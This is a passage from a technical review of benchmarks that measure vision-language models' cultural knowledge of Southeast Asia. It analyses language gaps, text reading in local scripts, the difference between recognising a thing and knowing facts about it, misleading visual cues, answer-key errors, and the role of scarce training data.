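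The size of the gap also depends on the subject. LLaVA scored 21 points lower on everyday life and 19 lower on objects and clothing when the questions were in the local language rather than English, but only 9 lower on geography and landmarks and 8 lower on pop culture. This may be because the names of places and celebrities often stay the same across languages, while words for household objects change.

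In CVQA, adding the country to the prompt changed the six open models' English scores by only −2.8 to +1.3 points, much less than the location cue did for some models in Rice-VL. CVQA gives no separate marks for naming a country, so the cue could not raise scores by supplying the country's name.

CVQA is a much weaker test of the cultural gap. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that it has no English-centred set for comparison, and that some regions' questions require simple identification while others require deeper knowledge. A lower score for Indonesia than for Spain could therefore mean that the Indonesian writers wrote harder questions.

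### MMAC: whether the answers agree

A model can get equal scores in two languages while giving different answers in each. If it gets 60 out of 100 questions right in Vietnamese and 60 in English, it could be right on the same 60 both times, or on only 20 of the same questions. In the second case, two people asking the same question about a picture, one in each language, would often get different answers, although the language gap would be zero.

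*MMAC* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2026) treats consistency across languages as a separate measure, defined as how stable a model's answers are when the language changes but the meaning does not. The benchmark, from the team behind MMA-ASIA, has 27,000 questions in ten languages and covers eight Asian countries. Three of these countries are in Southeast Asia: Indonesia, with questions in Indonesian and English; Vietnam, in Vietnamese and English; and Singapore, in English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

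The tested models include GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some are newer than those tested in CVQA. They often did better in English than in languages with little training data, but for Chinese and Japanese this advantage shrank or reversed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some local terms have no standard English name, such as Wuhu, a lineage among the ancestors of the Uyghurs. They translated such terms by spelling them phonetically or keeping a local form, which could make the English question harder to understand than the original.

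The comparison between countries uses each model's best score in any of the available languages. Vietnam averaged 63.0%, close to South Korea's 64.0%, the highest of the eight countries. This method keeps a model's weakness in a local language from lowering a country's score. However, it slightly favours Singapore, because the best of four scores tends to be higher than the best of two, even if the model knows both countries equally well.

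### WorldCuisines and misleading hints

A question's language can also be a clue to where a picture comes from. A model asked in Thai about an unfamiliar noodle soup may be more likely to guess a Thai dish, which would raise its accuracy on Thai food and lower it on Vietnamese food. The two-by-two design would then show an interaction between language and culture even if the model could retrieve the same facts in both languages.

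MMAC has some evidence that models use cultural hints in how a question is spoken. Gemini did better for five countries, and Qwen for six, when the same English questions were spoken with a local accent instead of a standard one. Zheng and colleagues think the accent helped the models identify the right culture.

*WorldCuisines* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) uses written questions about food to test the effect of hints directly. Its dataset has 6,045 images of 2,414 dishes, with parallel questions in 30 languages and dialects. About 15.5% of the images are Southeast Asian, according to Cahyawijaya and colleagues, and these cover every country in the region except Timor-Leste. The dataset includes only dishes with their own Wikipedia pages, which probably excludes many of the foods that models perform worst on.

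Some questions ask only for the name of the dish. Others add a correct location, for example by asking what people in Brazil call it. Misleading questions begin with an irrelevant remark. For example, the user says they ate at a Korean restaurant yesterday, then asks about a picture of eggs Benedict. The table gives the accuracy of four of the strongest models tested, averaged over all languages. The multiple-choice questions have five options, so chance accuracy is 20%.

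| Model | Multiple choice: no hint (%) | Correct hint (%) | Misleading hint (%) | Open-ended: no hint (%) | Correct hint (%) | Misleading hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 91.6 | 82.3 | 21.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.7 | 82.9 | 64.0 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.1 | 81.0 | 69.1 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 74.2 | 80.8 | 62.4 | 12.7 | 21.3 | 8.4 |

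The misleading remark lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 6 points for GPT-4o and almost 14 for Llama. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about a third and Gemini's by half. The three kinds of question do not use exactly the same images, so small differences may come from the dishes, but accuracy changed in the same direction for all four models. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

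Naming the country in every question, in both languages, would prevent the language from hinting at which country is meant. Ying and colleagues do this, so such a hint is unlikely to explain their Indonesian result.

For WorldCuisines, Winata and colleagues took dish names in other languages from Wikipedia and kept the English name when they found no translation. A model that gave the correct local name in an open-ended answer could therefore fail to match the reference, most likely in languages with a small Wikipedia.

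### Captions in English and in local languages

Captioning depends more on a model's language skills, because the model has to write several sentences instead of picking an option. For SEA-VL, Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested captioning with four open models from 2024, each with 7 to 10 billion parameters. They asked the models for three to five sentences naming any Southeast Asian food, traditions or landmarks in the picture, and included a location cue in some prompts. Annotators scored each caption's correctness from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (correct).

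| English captions by | Heritage images, no cue | Heritage images, with cue | Food images, no cue | Food images, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.68 | – | 2.98 | – |
| Pangea 7B | 2.36 | 2.12 | 2.48 | 2.14 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.10 | 2.46 | 2.24 | 2.10 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 2.10 |
| Maya 8B | 1.62 | 1.88 | 2.20 | 2.22 |

The best English captions were usable, though worse than those written by people. The location cue helped Qwen2-VL on heritage images and hurt Pangea on both sets. On food, three of the four models did worse with the cue, whereas a correct location had helped all four models in the table above name dishes. The captioning prompt may explain this difference. It told the models to name cultural items and gave a country, which could encourage them to name something typical that was not in the picture.

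The local-language test was much smaller. Each model captioned ten images per language in Thai, Malay, Tagalog, Indonesian and Vietnamese, for a total of 200 captions. Most were neither correct nor natural, though Pangea and Qwen2-VL did fairly well in Indonesian. The team continued in English only because the results were so poor.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues also report that the models often wrote in English instead of the requested language, particularly for Vietnamese. But the Vietnamese prompt printed in the paper specifies a caption "bằng tiếng Anh" ("in English"), while the prompts for the other four languages correctly specify the local one. If the team used the prompt as printed, the models that replied in English were following instructions, and the team counted a translator's mistake as a failure of the models. Repeating the Vietnamese test with a corrected prompt would take only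 40 captions.

### Reading text is a separate skill

A model can understand a question in Khmer and still be unable to read a Khmer shop sign. The question reaches the model as text, while the sign is part of the picture, so the image encoder has to recognize the letters. If a benchmark includes pictures of menus, posters or packaging, a model's failure to read the text could be mistaken for a lack of cultural knowledge.

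*SEA-Vision* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read 11 languages used in the region, including English, Chinese and Portuguese. In one task, models transcribed 15,234 document pages. The score is the normalised edit distance, roughly the share of characters that would have to change to correct the model's output, so 0 is perfect. In the other, models answered 7,496 questions about text in pictures such as receipts and signs.

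| Language | Reading error, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reading error, Qwen3-VL-32B | Questions right, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Questions right, Qwen3-VL-32B (%) | Average length of reference answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.154 | 0.133 | 69.1 | 71.7 | 31 |
| Indonesian | 0.124 | 0.098 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 38 |
| Malay | 0.122 | 0.085 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 38 |
| Filipino | 0.083 | 0.067 | 20.1 | 24.1 | 87 |
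| Vietnamese | 0.132 | 0.107 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 47 |
| Thai | 0.107 | 0.114 | 29.9 | 28.5 | 35 |
| Lao | 0.195 | 0.406 | 27.5 | 22.6 | 44 |
| Khmer | 0.278 | 0.727 | 28.9 | 15.7 | 29 |
| Burmese | 0.214 | 0.479 | 25.7 | 11.7 | 33 |

The models, especially Qwen, clearly have trouble reading Lao, Khmer and Burmese. Layout can't explain this, because the Khmer pages are simpler than the English ones, with about 8 blocks of content per page compared with 26. Thai has its own script too, but both models read it about as well as they read Vietnamese.

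The question scores are harder to interpret. Gemini made fewer reading errors in Filipino than in any other language in the table, but it answered only 20.1% of the Filipino questions correctly, a lower share than in Khmer. The scoring method may explain this, since an answer is marked correct only if it contains a complete reference answer, and the Filipino reference answers are almost three times as long as the English ones.

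Gemini scored almost 19 points lower in Malay than in Indonesian, although the two languages are closely related, the reference answers are equally long, and both models read both languages well. This suggests that the Malay pictures or questions were harder. The drop from English to Malay therefore does not measure the effect of language alone.

Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest average score of the 12 models. Yue and colleagues name Qwen3-VL as an example of the models that drafted the questions and answers, so it may have had an advantage. Native speakers checked the drafts, but that would not remove a bias toward questions that this family of models can easily answer.

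### Vietnamese exams: good reading, wrong answers

*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, examines more closely what goes wrong after a model has read the text. It contains 2,548 multiple-choice questions from school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. Each question is a single image that contains the Vietnamese text, the options and a diagram, map or traffic scene. The questions test reading and reasoning and have very little to do with culture.

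Open models averaged 37%. Closed models averaged 58% without extended reasoning and 78% with it. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 86.3%. The average Vietnamese school-leaver scored 66.5% on the exam subjects, and the top students scored close to 100%.

Dang and colleagues then tested reading separately, by asking models to transcribe the text of 210 questions. Four of the five closed models got between 4% and 6% of the characters wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 14% wrong. Error rates for the open models ranged from 9% to over 200%. A rate can exceed 100% because a model can invent text. Dang and colleagues conclude that poor reading holds back the open models, while the closed models mainly fail at finding the relevant part of the picture and reasoning about it.

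As a check, the models received the question and options as ordinary text, with only the diagram as an image. Reasoning models gained about 2 points, which supports the conclusion. But Claude Sonnet 4 gained almost 14 and GPT-4.1 more than 9, although both had transcribed the text very accurately. A model that can transcribe a page may still struggle to read it and solve a problem at the same time, so good transcription does not rule out reading as part of the difficulty.

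Without the diagram, the five closed models still averaged 51%, twice the score expected from guessing. Dang and colleagues found that about 42% of the wrong answers were the same with and without the diagram.

They also translated the 210 questions into English, including the labels in the diagrams. Average accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or about five questions, which is no larger than the differences they found when individual models repeated a test of the same size. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better in English. They take the drop as a sign that translation loses meaning, but it is safer to conclude that translation did not help, so understanding Vietnamese was probably not the main obstacle for these models. This may not hold for Khmer or Lao, which even strong models read less well.

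### The same answer for everyone?

A language gap is a fault only if the answer should be the same in every language. Manea and Libovický describe two goals that can conflict. Language neutrality means treating the same thing the same way in every language, so a photograph of a dog shows a dog whichever language is used. Cultural awareness means adapting to the user, so a request for a typical family meal might bring up turkey for an American and miso soup for someone in Japan.

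Some answers about a photograph should be the same in every language, while others should depend on local custom. If a user uploads a picture of a white outfit and asks its colour, the model should say white in every language. If the user asks whether it is suitable for a funeral, the answer should depend on where the funeral is, since white is a traditional colour of mourning in Vietnam and Cambodia but not in France. A consistency test that included the funeral question without naming a place would penalise a model for giving sensible local advice.

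Language is also a poor guide to where someone is. A question in Malay could come from Malaysia, Singapore or Brunei, and many people in Manila and Singapore use English every day. A model that assumes English questions come from Americans would give these people the wrong advice. Asking users where they are, or using a location they have already given, is more reliable than guessing from the language.

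Benchmarks can test separately whether a model answers consistently across languages and whether it adapts its advice to the user. For questions of fact, or questions that name a place, the correct answer is the same in every language, so a consistency score is fair. It has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that calls khao poon "laksa" in every language is consistent but wrong. For advice that depends on the user, people from each community would need to write the questions and mark the answers. Manea and Libovický point out that scores from such tests are never directly comparable across languages, so they can show how well a model serves Vietnamese users, but not whether it serves them better than it serves Thai users.

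## Separating failure to recognise from failure to know

A model that calls khao poon "laksa" in both Lao and English has probably understood the question. It may have failed to recognise the soup in the picture, or it may know nothing about khao poon. The difference matters for improving the model, because more text about Lao food won't help much if the model already knows the dish but can't recognise it in a photograph.

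### One fact, asked twice

The simplest way to tell these failures apart is to ask for the same fact twice, once with the thing's name and once with only its picture. For example, a tester could ask "On what occasions do people in Laos serve khao poon?" and then, with a photograph of the dish, "On what occasions do people in Laos serve this soup?", giving the same answer options both times.

| Asked by name | Asked by picture | Likely explanation |
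|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model recognises the dish and knows the fact |
| Right | Wrong | It knows the fact but did not recognise the dish |
| Wrong | Wrong | It lacks the fact, and may or may not recognise the dish |
| Wrong | Right | The picture gave the answer away, or the model knows the dish under another name |

Any of these results can also come from a lucky or unlucky guess, so the test only works over many questions. Guessing also makes the drop in score smaller than the share of things the model failed to recognise. Suppose a model scores N when it gets the name, P when it gets only the picture, and g on things it does not recognise. If it recognises a share r of the things, then

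P = r × N + (1 − r) × g, so r = (P − g)/(N − g)

A model that falls from 80% to 60% on four-option questions, where guessing earns 25%, recognises about 64% of the things and misses the other 36%, although its score falls by only 20 points. The formula assumes that the model knows as much about the things it misses as about those it recognises. If obscure things are harder both to recognise and to know about, the formula overestimates how many the model recognises.

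### Churches, forts and bridges

Tanawpamana, the benchmark of Philippine heritage sites from October 2026, includes a pair of this kind. De Leon and colleagues collected one image for each of 499 sites, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. They included every site with one of four high official designations, such as National Cultural Treasure, then added others to fill gaps in their ten categories, which include religious buildings, old houses, bridges and military structures. They cropped out captions and labels so that models could not read the answer in the image.

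Of the 4,046 questions, 1,960 test recognition. The model is given either a picture and four names or a name and four pictures, and must choose the match. The wrong options come from other categories in the easy version and from the same category as the correct answer in the hard version. The seven models scored between 90.0% and 99.2% on the easy questions and between 58.5% and 92.9% on the hard ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest on both, and its score was 6.3 points lower on the hard questions, compared with drops of 25.6 to 31.5 points for the other six.

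Scores on the easy questions are weak evidence that a model recognises particular sites, because any church is easy to tell from a bridge, a fort and a house. The hard questions require more than telling types of structure apart, and churches were among the most difficult, with an average score of 55.2%.

This helps explain the odd result that models did worse on sites with high designations (61.9%) than on the rest (74.1%). Religious buildings make up 44.2% of the first group and 3.5% of the second. When De Leon and colleagues gave both groups the same mix of categories, the gap shrank from 12.3 points to 5.7, though highly designated sites still scored lower. Looking like many other sites seems to have made a site harder to recognise.

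The name-and-picture pair asks which of four areas of the country a site is in, with one version giving the site's name and the other showing its picture. All seven models did worse with the picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell by 7.6 points, from 91.2% to 83.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 7.8. GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each fell by 24.0 points, or about 120 fewer correct answers across the 499 sites.

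With g set to the chance level of 34.7%, the score from always answering "Luzon", the formula suggests that Gemini failed to recognise about 13% of the sites, nearly twice the drop in its score. De Leon and colleagues also read a sample of the one-sentence explanations that Gemini gave with its wrong answers. In the picture version, it had usually mistaken the site for another and given that site's location. This is consistent with a recognition failure, though a model's explanation doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

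Part of the drop may come from the names. The names of many Philippine sites include their town, as in Manila Cathedral, so a model can locate them without knowing anything else about them. This raises the score when the site is named and makes recognition look worse than it is. A fairer comparison would leave out sites whose names include a place.

With only one image per site, a failure could also be due to an awkward angle or poor light. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it is unclear how many of these sites a well-travelled Filipino could place from one photograph. An old stone house may look much the same on several islands. The models were mostly small or older, and De Leon and colleagues turned off optional reasoning, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

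### When the picture gives more away than the name

Accuracy does not always drop when a picture replaces a name. *BLEnD-Vis* tests everyday facts with three forms of question, and the picture form turned out to be the easiest. The original question names a region and asks, for example, what people there eat on a certain occasion. The rephrased question names the food and asks which region it belongs to, and the picture question replaces the food's name with an image. Each form has 21,782 four-option questions covering 16 regions. The only two in Southeast Asia are Indonesia, with 1,451 questions, and the Indonesian province of West Java, with 1,196.

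The table gives the average accuracy of 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Region | Original question (%) | Thing named (%) | Thing pictured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 52.8 | 59.0 | 73.5 |
| West Java | 44.2 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| United Kingdom | 66.0 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| United States | 64.9 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| Average of 16 regions | 53.8 | 51.9 | 69.6 |

Recognising what a picture shows can't give a model a fact it doesn't have, so the pictures must contain extra information. The likely source is the image generator, which drew each picture from a prompt that included the region. If the prompt asks for rice pudding in Indonesia, the generator may add a banana leaf and a batik tablecloth, which hint at the country, while the words "rice pudding" fit dozens of countries.

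BLEnD-Vis also reports how often models got both versions right, and this makes it possible to work out all four outcomes of the paired test. For GPT-4o they are:

| | Right by picture | Wrong by picture |
|---|---|---|
| Right by name | 60.8% | 2.5% |
| Wrong by name | 31.2% | 5.5% |

GPT-4o rarely got a question wrong by picture when it got it right by name, so its results show very little recognition failure. BLEnD-Vis treats the 60.8% as a sign that even the best model is inconsistent between text and images, but almost all of that inconsistency comes from questions GPT-4o got right by picture and wrong by name. By contrast, DeepSeek-VL2-small, the second-weakest model on the combined measure, was right by name and wrong by picture on 24.5% of the questions.

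The generated images don't seem to be unusually easy or hard. On 100 facts, three models averaged 74.7% with the generated images and 76.3% with real photographs that annotators found online. Real photographs of Indonesian food often show an Indonesian table too, so this check can't rule out clues in the background.

The answer options for West Java are also a problem. If a question offers both "West Java" and "Indonesia", a model that picks Indonesia for a West Javanese snack is correct in the ordinary sense but is marked wrong. The makers filtered out questions where a wrong option was also a known valid answer, but this filter catches the problem only if the snack appears in the Indonesian answer list.

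A model may score low on picture questions even if it recognises the images and knows the facts. PaliGemma 2 10B scored 52.7% on a held-out set of picture questions, then 92.6% after training on text-only questions about facts outside the test. It must therefore have been able to recognise most of the images before the training, and probably had trouble with the form of the question.

### Larger models know more but recognise little more

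*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the paired test to a much wider range of concepts. Its benchmark, CulturalBind, has 3,216 images of 1,090 cultural concepts, such as dishes, instruments, animals and sports. Each concept is a kind of thing with many examples, such as dadar gulung, an Indonesian pancake rolled around sweetened coconut, rather than a single landmark like Angkor Wat.

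Southeast Asia accounts for 164 of the concepts and 533 of the images, or about 15% and 17%. The published counts are not broken down by country. One of the two sources for the concepts has a set for Indonesian but for no other Southeast Asian language, so Indonesia may be over-represented.

GPT-5.2 wrote the factual questions from Wikipedia articles, avoiding facts visible in the image. In the picture version, a phrase such as "this wind instrument" replaced the concept's name. Models also had to describe each concept from its name alone and name it from a picture. All the questions were in English. A judge model scored the answers, and its scores closely matched human scores on a sample of 150.

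| Model | Describes it, given the name (%) | Facts, asked by name (%) | Names it from a picture (%) | Facts, asked by picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 35.7 | 24.8 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.9 | 38.9 | 25.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.2 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4 | 47.1 | 36.3 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 21.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8 | 52.2 | 43.1 | 33.7 |
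| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 67.7 | 44.6 | 40.2 |

Between the 4B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, the share of concepts the model could describe rose by 21 percentage points, but the share it could name from pictures rose by less than 2. Between the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, description rose by 29 points and naming by 11. Description may have improved more because a larger version of a model often has a much bigger language model but much the same image encoder.

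A picture could also lower the score by distracting the model, so Nikandrou and colleagues asked three models the factual questions with both the name and the picture. Gemma 3 12B scored 43.1% with the name alone, 45.2% with both, and 26.8% with only the picture. The other two models showed the same pattern. Adding the picture to the name did not lower scores, which is good evidence that the models lost points on the picture alone because they did not recognise what it showed. None of the other studies here has as clean a control.

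GPT-5.2 has the largest drop between the two kinds of factual question, 27.5 points, but this figure is probably too high. The team removed questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture, so it had less chance than the other models of getting picture questions right by a lucky guess.

Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that knowing about a concept and recognising it are largely separate. GPT-5.2 did recognise more of the concepts it could describe (41.0%) than of those it could not (18.8%). (Both figures are below the model's overall 44.6%, so the team must have counted more strictly here than for the table.) But the quality of a description only weakly predicted whether the model would recognise that particular concept, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.37.

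The correlations were weakest for the strongest models, partly because of how correlation is calculated. GPT-5.2 described more than 90% of the concepts, and when the group of failures is that small, the correlation is low even if the difference between the two groups is large. Qwen3-VL-8B had a slightly smaller difference than GPT-5.2 (21.1 points against 22.2) but a much higher correlation (0.29 against 0.18).

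These results all combine the 14 regions. Nikandrou and colleagues report that models did substantially worse on some regions, including Southeast Asia, North Africa and Eastern Europe, than on North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Food had the lowest recognition scores of any subject, 24.6% on average, so a region whose concepts are mostly dishes will appear harder for that reason alone.

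### Teaching a model the missing name

If a model has learned the facts about dadar gulung but can't recognise the pancake in a picture, teaching it to do so should let it answer questions about the picture. Nikandrou and colleagues tested this with knowledge editing, which makes a small, targeted change to a trained model. When a model failed to recognise a concept in a picture, they edited the model to give the right name.

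The edits fixed the model's errors on the pictures used to make them. One method retrained the last layer of Qwen3-VL-4B's language model separately for each of 871 recognition errors. The model then correctly named all the pictures used for the edits and 63.4% of other pictures of the same things, but it could answer only 14.1% of the factual questions about the first group. With MEND, in which a second network predicts the changes to make, it named 85.9% of the other pictures and answered 12.5% of the factual questions.

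The factual answers had hardly changed. In a sample of 448 questions with pictures put to edited versions of this model, 23 answers went from wrong to right, 29 went from right to wrong, and 396 stayed as they were.

This doesn't fit the idea that a model can use everything it knows about a concept once it recognises it. Perhaps the models lacked these facts, since the edits covered only concepts they had failed to recognise, and models tend to know less about those. Nikandrou and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on work on how models recall facts. A network processes its input in layers, and it may identify a pictured thing only after the layers that retrieve facts about it. An edit near the end of the network could then supply the name too late to be useful. Asking the same 448 questions with each concept named would help to decide between these explanations, because a model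 that answered them correctly would have the facts.

Editing also works poorly when a model has many gaps to repair. When the team applied edits one after another to the same model, accuracy had fallen sharply by the fiftieth edit. After 250 edits, two of the methods had reduced the accuracy of both Qwen models to nearly zero. The Southeast Asian part of CulturalBind alone has 164 concepts, more than three times the number of edits by which accuracy had fallen sharply.

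### Flags, landmarks and foreign streets

A model can also recognise a thing, know where it comes from, and still give the wrong country because something else in the picture misled it. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* tests this with ConfusedTourist, a benchmark that has pictures of 243 dishes, clothes and musical instruments, and 5,208 altered versions in which a foreign flag, landmark or both appear with the item. The paper reports 57 countries but lists 53. The Southeast Asian ones are Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

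One of the two kinds of alteration pastes a small flag or landmark into a corner of the image and leaves the item unchanged. In the other, an image generator redraws the item in a foreign scene. The misleading cue comes from a nearby country or a distant one. The table shows how often models named the correct country when the cue was a flag.

| Model | No cue (%) | Pasted flag, distant country (%) | Pasted flag, nearby country (%) | Redrawn scene, distant flag (%) | Redrawn scene, nearby flag (%) |
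|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7 | 64.5 | 49.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 | 63.5 | 34.1 | 43.6 | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 37.1 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9 | 10.4 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 5.7 |

A distant country's flag in the corner of the image hardly affected GPT-5 and Gemini, but a nearby country's flag lowered their scores by 17 and 31 points. The models seem to rely on a flag more when it is plausible, for example when a Thai dish appears with a Vietnamese flag rather than a Brazilian one.

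The pasted flags influenced Qwen3-VL-8B most. When the flag came from a nearby country, 94% of Qwen's wrong answers named that country, compared with 76% of GPT-5's. Qwen still named the item correctly in 19.9% of these pictures but the country in only 8.1%, so in at least 11.8% it got the item right and the country wrong. Counting these errors as recognition failures in a location test would be a mistake.

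The benchmark's finding that GPT-5 held up relatively well on Southeast Asian items rests on few examples. If the 243 items are spread evenly across the countries, the five Southeast Asian countries have about 23 in total.

Kim and colleagues studied less obvious cues in their culture-mixing benchmark. Its 247 dishes include ten each from Indonesia and the Philippines. Every dish appears alone on a white background, and then with another dish, a foreign street or landmark behind it, or both. On average, 15% of the models' answers changed to the country of the added dish or background, and another 12% changed to a different country on the same continent. Backgrounds had a much larger effect than a second dish. Telling a model to ignore the surroundings barely helped. On images with a background, the instruction raised Ovis2.5-9B's score from 5.7% to 6.0%, and training it on about 5,000 of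 these images raised the score to 8.6%.

### Errors that come from the editing

ConfusedTourist provides some evidence that an odd picture may cause errors that have nothing to do with culture. Pasting a distant landmark into the corner had almost no effect on GPT-5, which scored 66.4%. When the image generator redrew the item in front of such a landmark, the score fell to 53.1%, or about 13 more errors per 100 pictures. Only about 5 of those 13 errors named the landmark's country, whereas most should have if the landmark had caused them.

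The rest may come from the redrawing. A generator that changes the shape of a rice cake or the pattern of a woven skirt can remove the detail that identifies it. The team rated 130 of the redrawn images at an average of 4.49 out of 5, but the scale measured how naturally the added flag or landmark blended in, not whether the item was still a good example of its kind. Redrawing each item in a plain room, with no foreign cue, would show how much damage the generator does by itself.

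Kim and colleagues were more careful about this. People compared the edited images with the originals, and the team regenerated any in which the food had changed. They also tested images with an apple, a car, scissors or a teddy bear added instead of something cultural. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was similar or lower with the cultural additions than with these objects, so clutter probably causes some of the loss, and culture adds to it.

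They then tested the models on 100 real photographs, half showing foods from a single culture and half showing foods from different cultures. Accuracy was highest when the other food came from the same culture, lower when the dish was cropped out and shown alone, and lowest when the foods came from different cultures. An image generator could not have distorted the food in these photographs, so the effect of mixing cultures is real, at least for dishes on a shared table. The photographs did not include foreign streets or landmarks, which had the largest effect in the generated images.

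### The same thing under another name

Some apparent failures come from debatable labels in the answer key. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark, the question is which country a dish is "most closely associated with", and the key lists laksa under Indonesia and rendang under the Philippines. Many people would answer Malaysia or Singapore for laksa and Indonesia for rendang. Both labels are still defensible, since Indonesia has its own kinds of laksa and the Maranao people of Mindanao make a version of rendang.

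Errors in the answer key also affect the pattern in the wrong answers, which leaned towards India and China. The benchmark lists chapati under Kenya and char siu, a Cantonese roast pork, under Japan. A model that answers "India" and "China" is marked wrong on both and appears biased towards those countries. The changes caused by backgrounds are more trustworthy because they don't depend on the key. If a model says "Indonesia" for a dish on a white background and "Mexico" for the same dish in a Mexican street, at least one answer is wrong whatever the label says.

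The names of the things themselves are harder to deal with. Malaysians know a pancake much like dadar gulung as kuih ketayap. A model that learned about it from Malaysian websites might answer "kuih ketayap" when shown a picture of dadar gulung, and under a strict answer key this would count as a failure to recognise it. The same model might also fail to answer text questions about "dadar gulung", which would look like missing knowledge.

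Scoring rules can make this worse by rejecting correct answers. ConfusedTourist accepts an answer only if it appears within a listed name, so "chicken adobo" fails if the list has only "adobo". Kim and colleagues allow small spelling differences, but they list one American dish, jambalaya, as "Jum-buh-lie-ahh". The usual spelling is too different to match unless the answer key also includes it.

Factual questions about a picture avoid part of the problem, since the model never has to produce the name. A model can identify the pancake's filling whether it learned the dish as dadar gulung or kuih ketayap. For the other half of the pair, testers can ask the question once with each name used in the region. They should not keep only the best result, because each extra name gives the model another chance to guess correctly. With two names and four options, a model that guessed independently each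 time would get at least one answer right 44% of the time.

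## Testing whether scarce training data explains the gaps

A model that fails to recognise dadar gulung may have seen hardly any pictures of it in training. Scarce training data is the usual explanation for the region's low scores. If it is correct, a model should do worse on items that were rare in its training data than on more common items that are equally hard to identify. Testing this requires a count of how often each item appears in the training data and a way to allow for difficulty, and studies of Southeast Asian content have rarely had either.

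### Evidence from public training data

The best evidence comes from small models trained on public datasets. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets and counted how often each appeared in the training data. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and a tagging program also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

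accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Each tenfold increase in images therefore adds b points to a dish's score. If b were 8, raising the score by 16 points would take 100 times as many images. A rare dish with 100 images would need 10,000, and a common dish with 10,000 would need a million.

Common things are also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could also explain why models recognize them more accurately. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a dataset of 200 million and studied models trained on the rest. Frequency still predicted accuracy. This is good evidence that scarce data lowers accuracy in general, but CLIP models only match pictures with names, and most of the concepts came from general test sets. Rare things may also be inherently harder to tell apart.

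For larger systems, researchers usually replace the training-data count with a stand-in such as Wikipedia page views. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about pictured subjects by looking them up, and reports 74.3% accuracy on subjects whose pages get over 10,000 views a month and 41.2% on those with under 100. Training explains only part of the gap, because 26% of the 1,200 failures that annotators examined involved a subject missing from the system's reference material.

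The effect also depends on the model. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), a test of text knowledge, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.24 for obscure subjects to 0.39 for popular ones, while Llama 4 Scout's stayed between 0.06 and 0.08. If a model's recall is low even for popular subjects, it can't fall much further for obscure ones, so a flat result from a weak model is poor evidence against the scarce-data explanation.

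Indirect measures of how well training data covers a subject often disagree. *Think Before You Link* (2026), which uses test data in five languages including Indonesian and Vietnamese, compares several measures of rarity and finds that the 5% of subjects each measure ranks as rarest overlap by only 37% on average. Where the training data is public, a direct count is better. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses direct counts for the open language model OLMo and compares them with page views.

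### How much of the web is Southeast Asian?

Cahyawijaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.12% of the images in CC3M are culturally relevant to Southeast Asia, and 0.05% of those in WiT, a collection of 11.5 million images from Wikipedia. Both figures look tiny for a region with more than 8% of the world's people, but the CC3M figure counts only images that passed a strict similarity filter, which discarded more relevant images than it kept.

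The last column below adds back the relevant images from the three bands just under the threshold, using the published counts and relevance rates.

| Dataset | Images searched | Passed the filter | Estimated relevant, all five bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.02 million | 0.12% | 0.59% |
| COYO (sample) | 1.67 million | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| WiT (Southeast Asian languages only) | 1.47 million | 0.32% | 1.5% |

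The estimate for CC3M is about five times the published one, and it still excludes the 99% of images that fall below the lowest band. Cahyawijaya and colleagues judged that only a tiny fraction of those images were relevant. If that fraction were 1%, relevant images would make up about 1.6% of CC3M.

The team searched only the part of WiT with text in Southeast Asian languages, so the WiT figure also leaves out images such as a photograph of Angkor Wat captioned only in English or French. Yet the 0.05% appears to be a share of the whole collection, since the 4,752 images that passed are 0.04% of 11.5 million.

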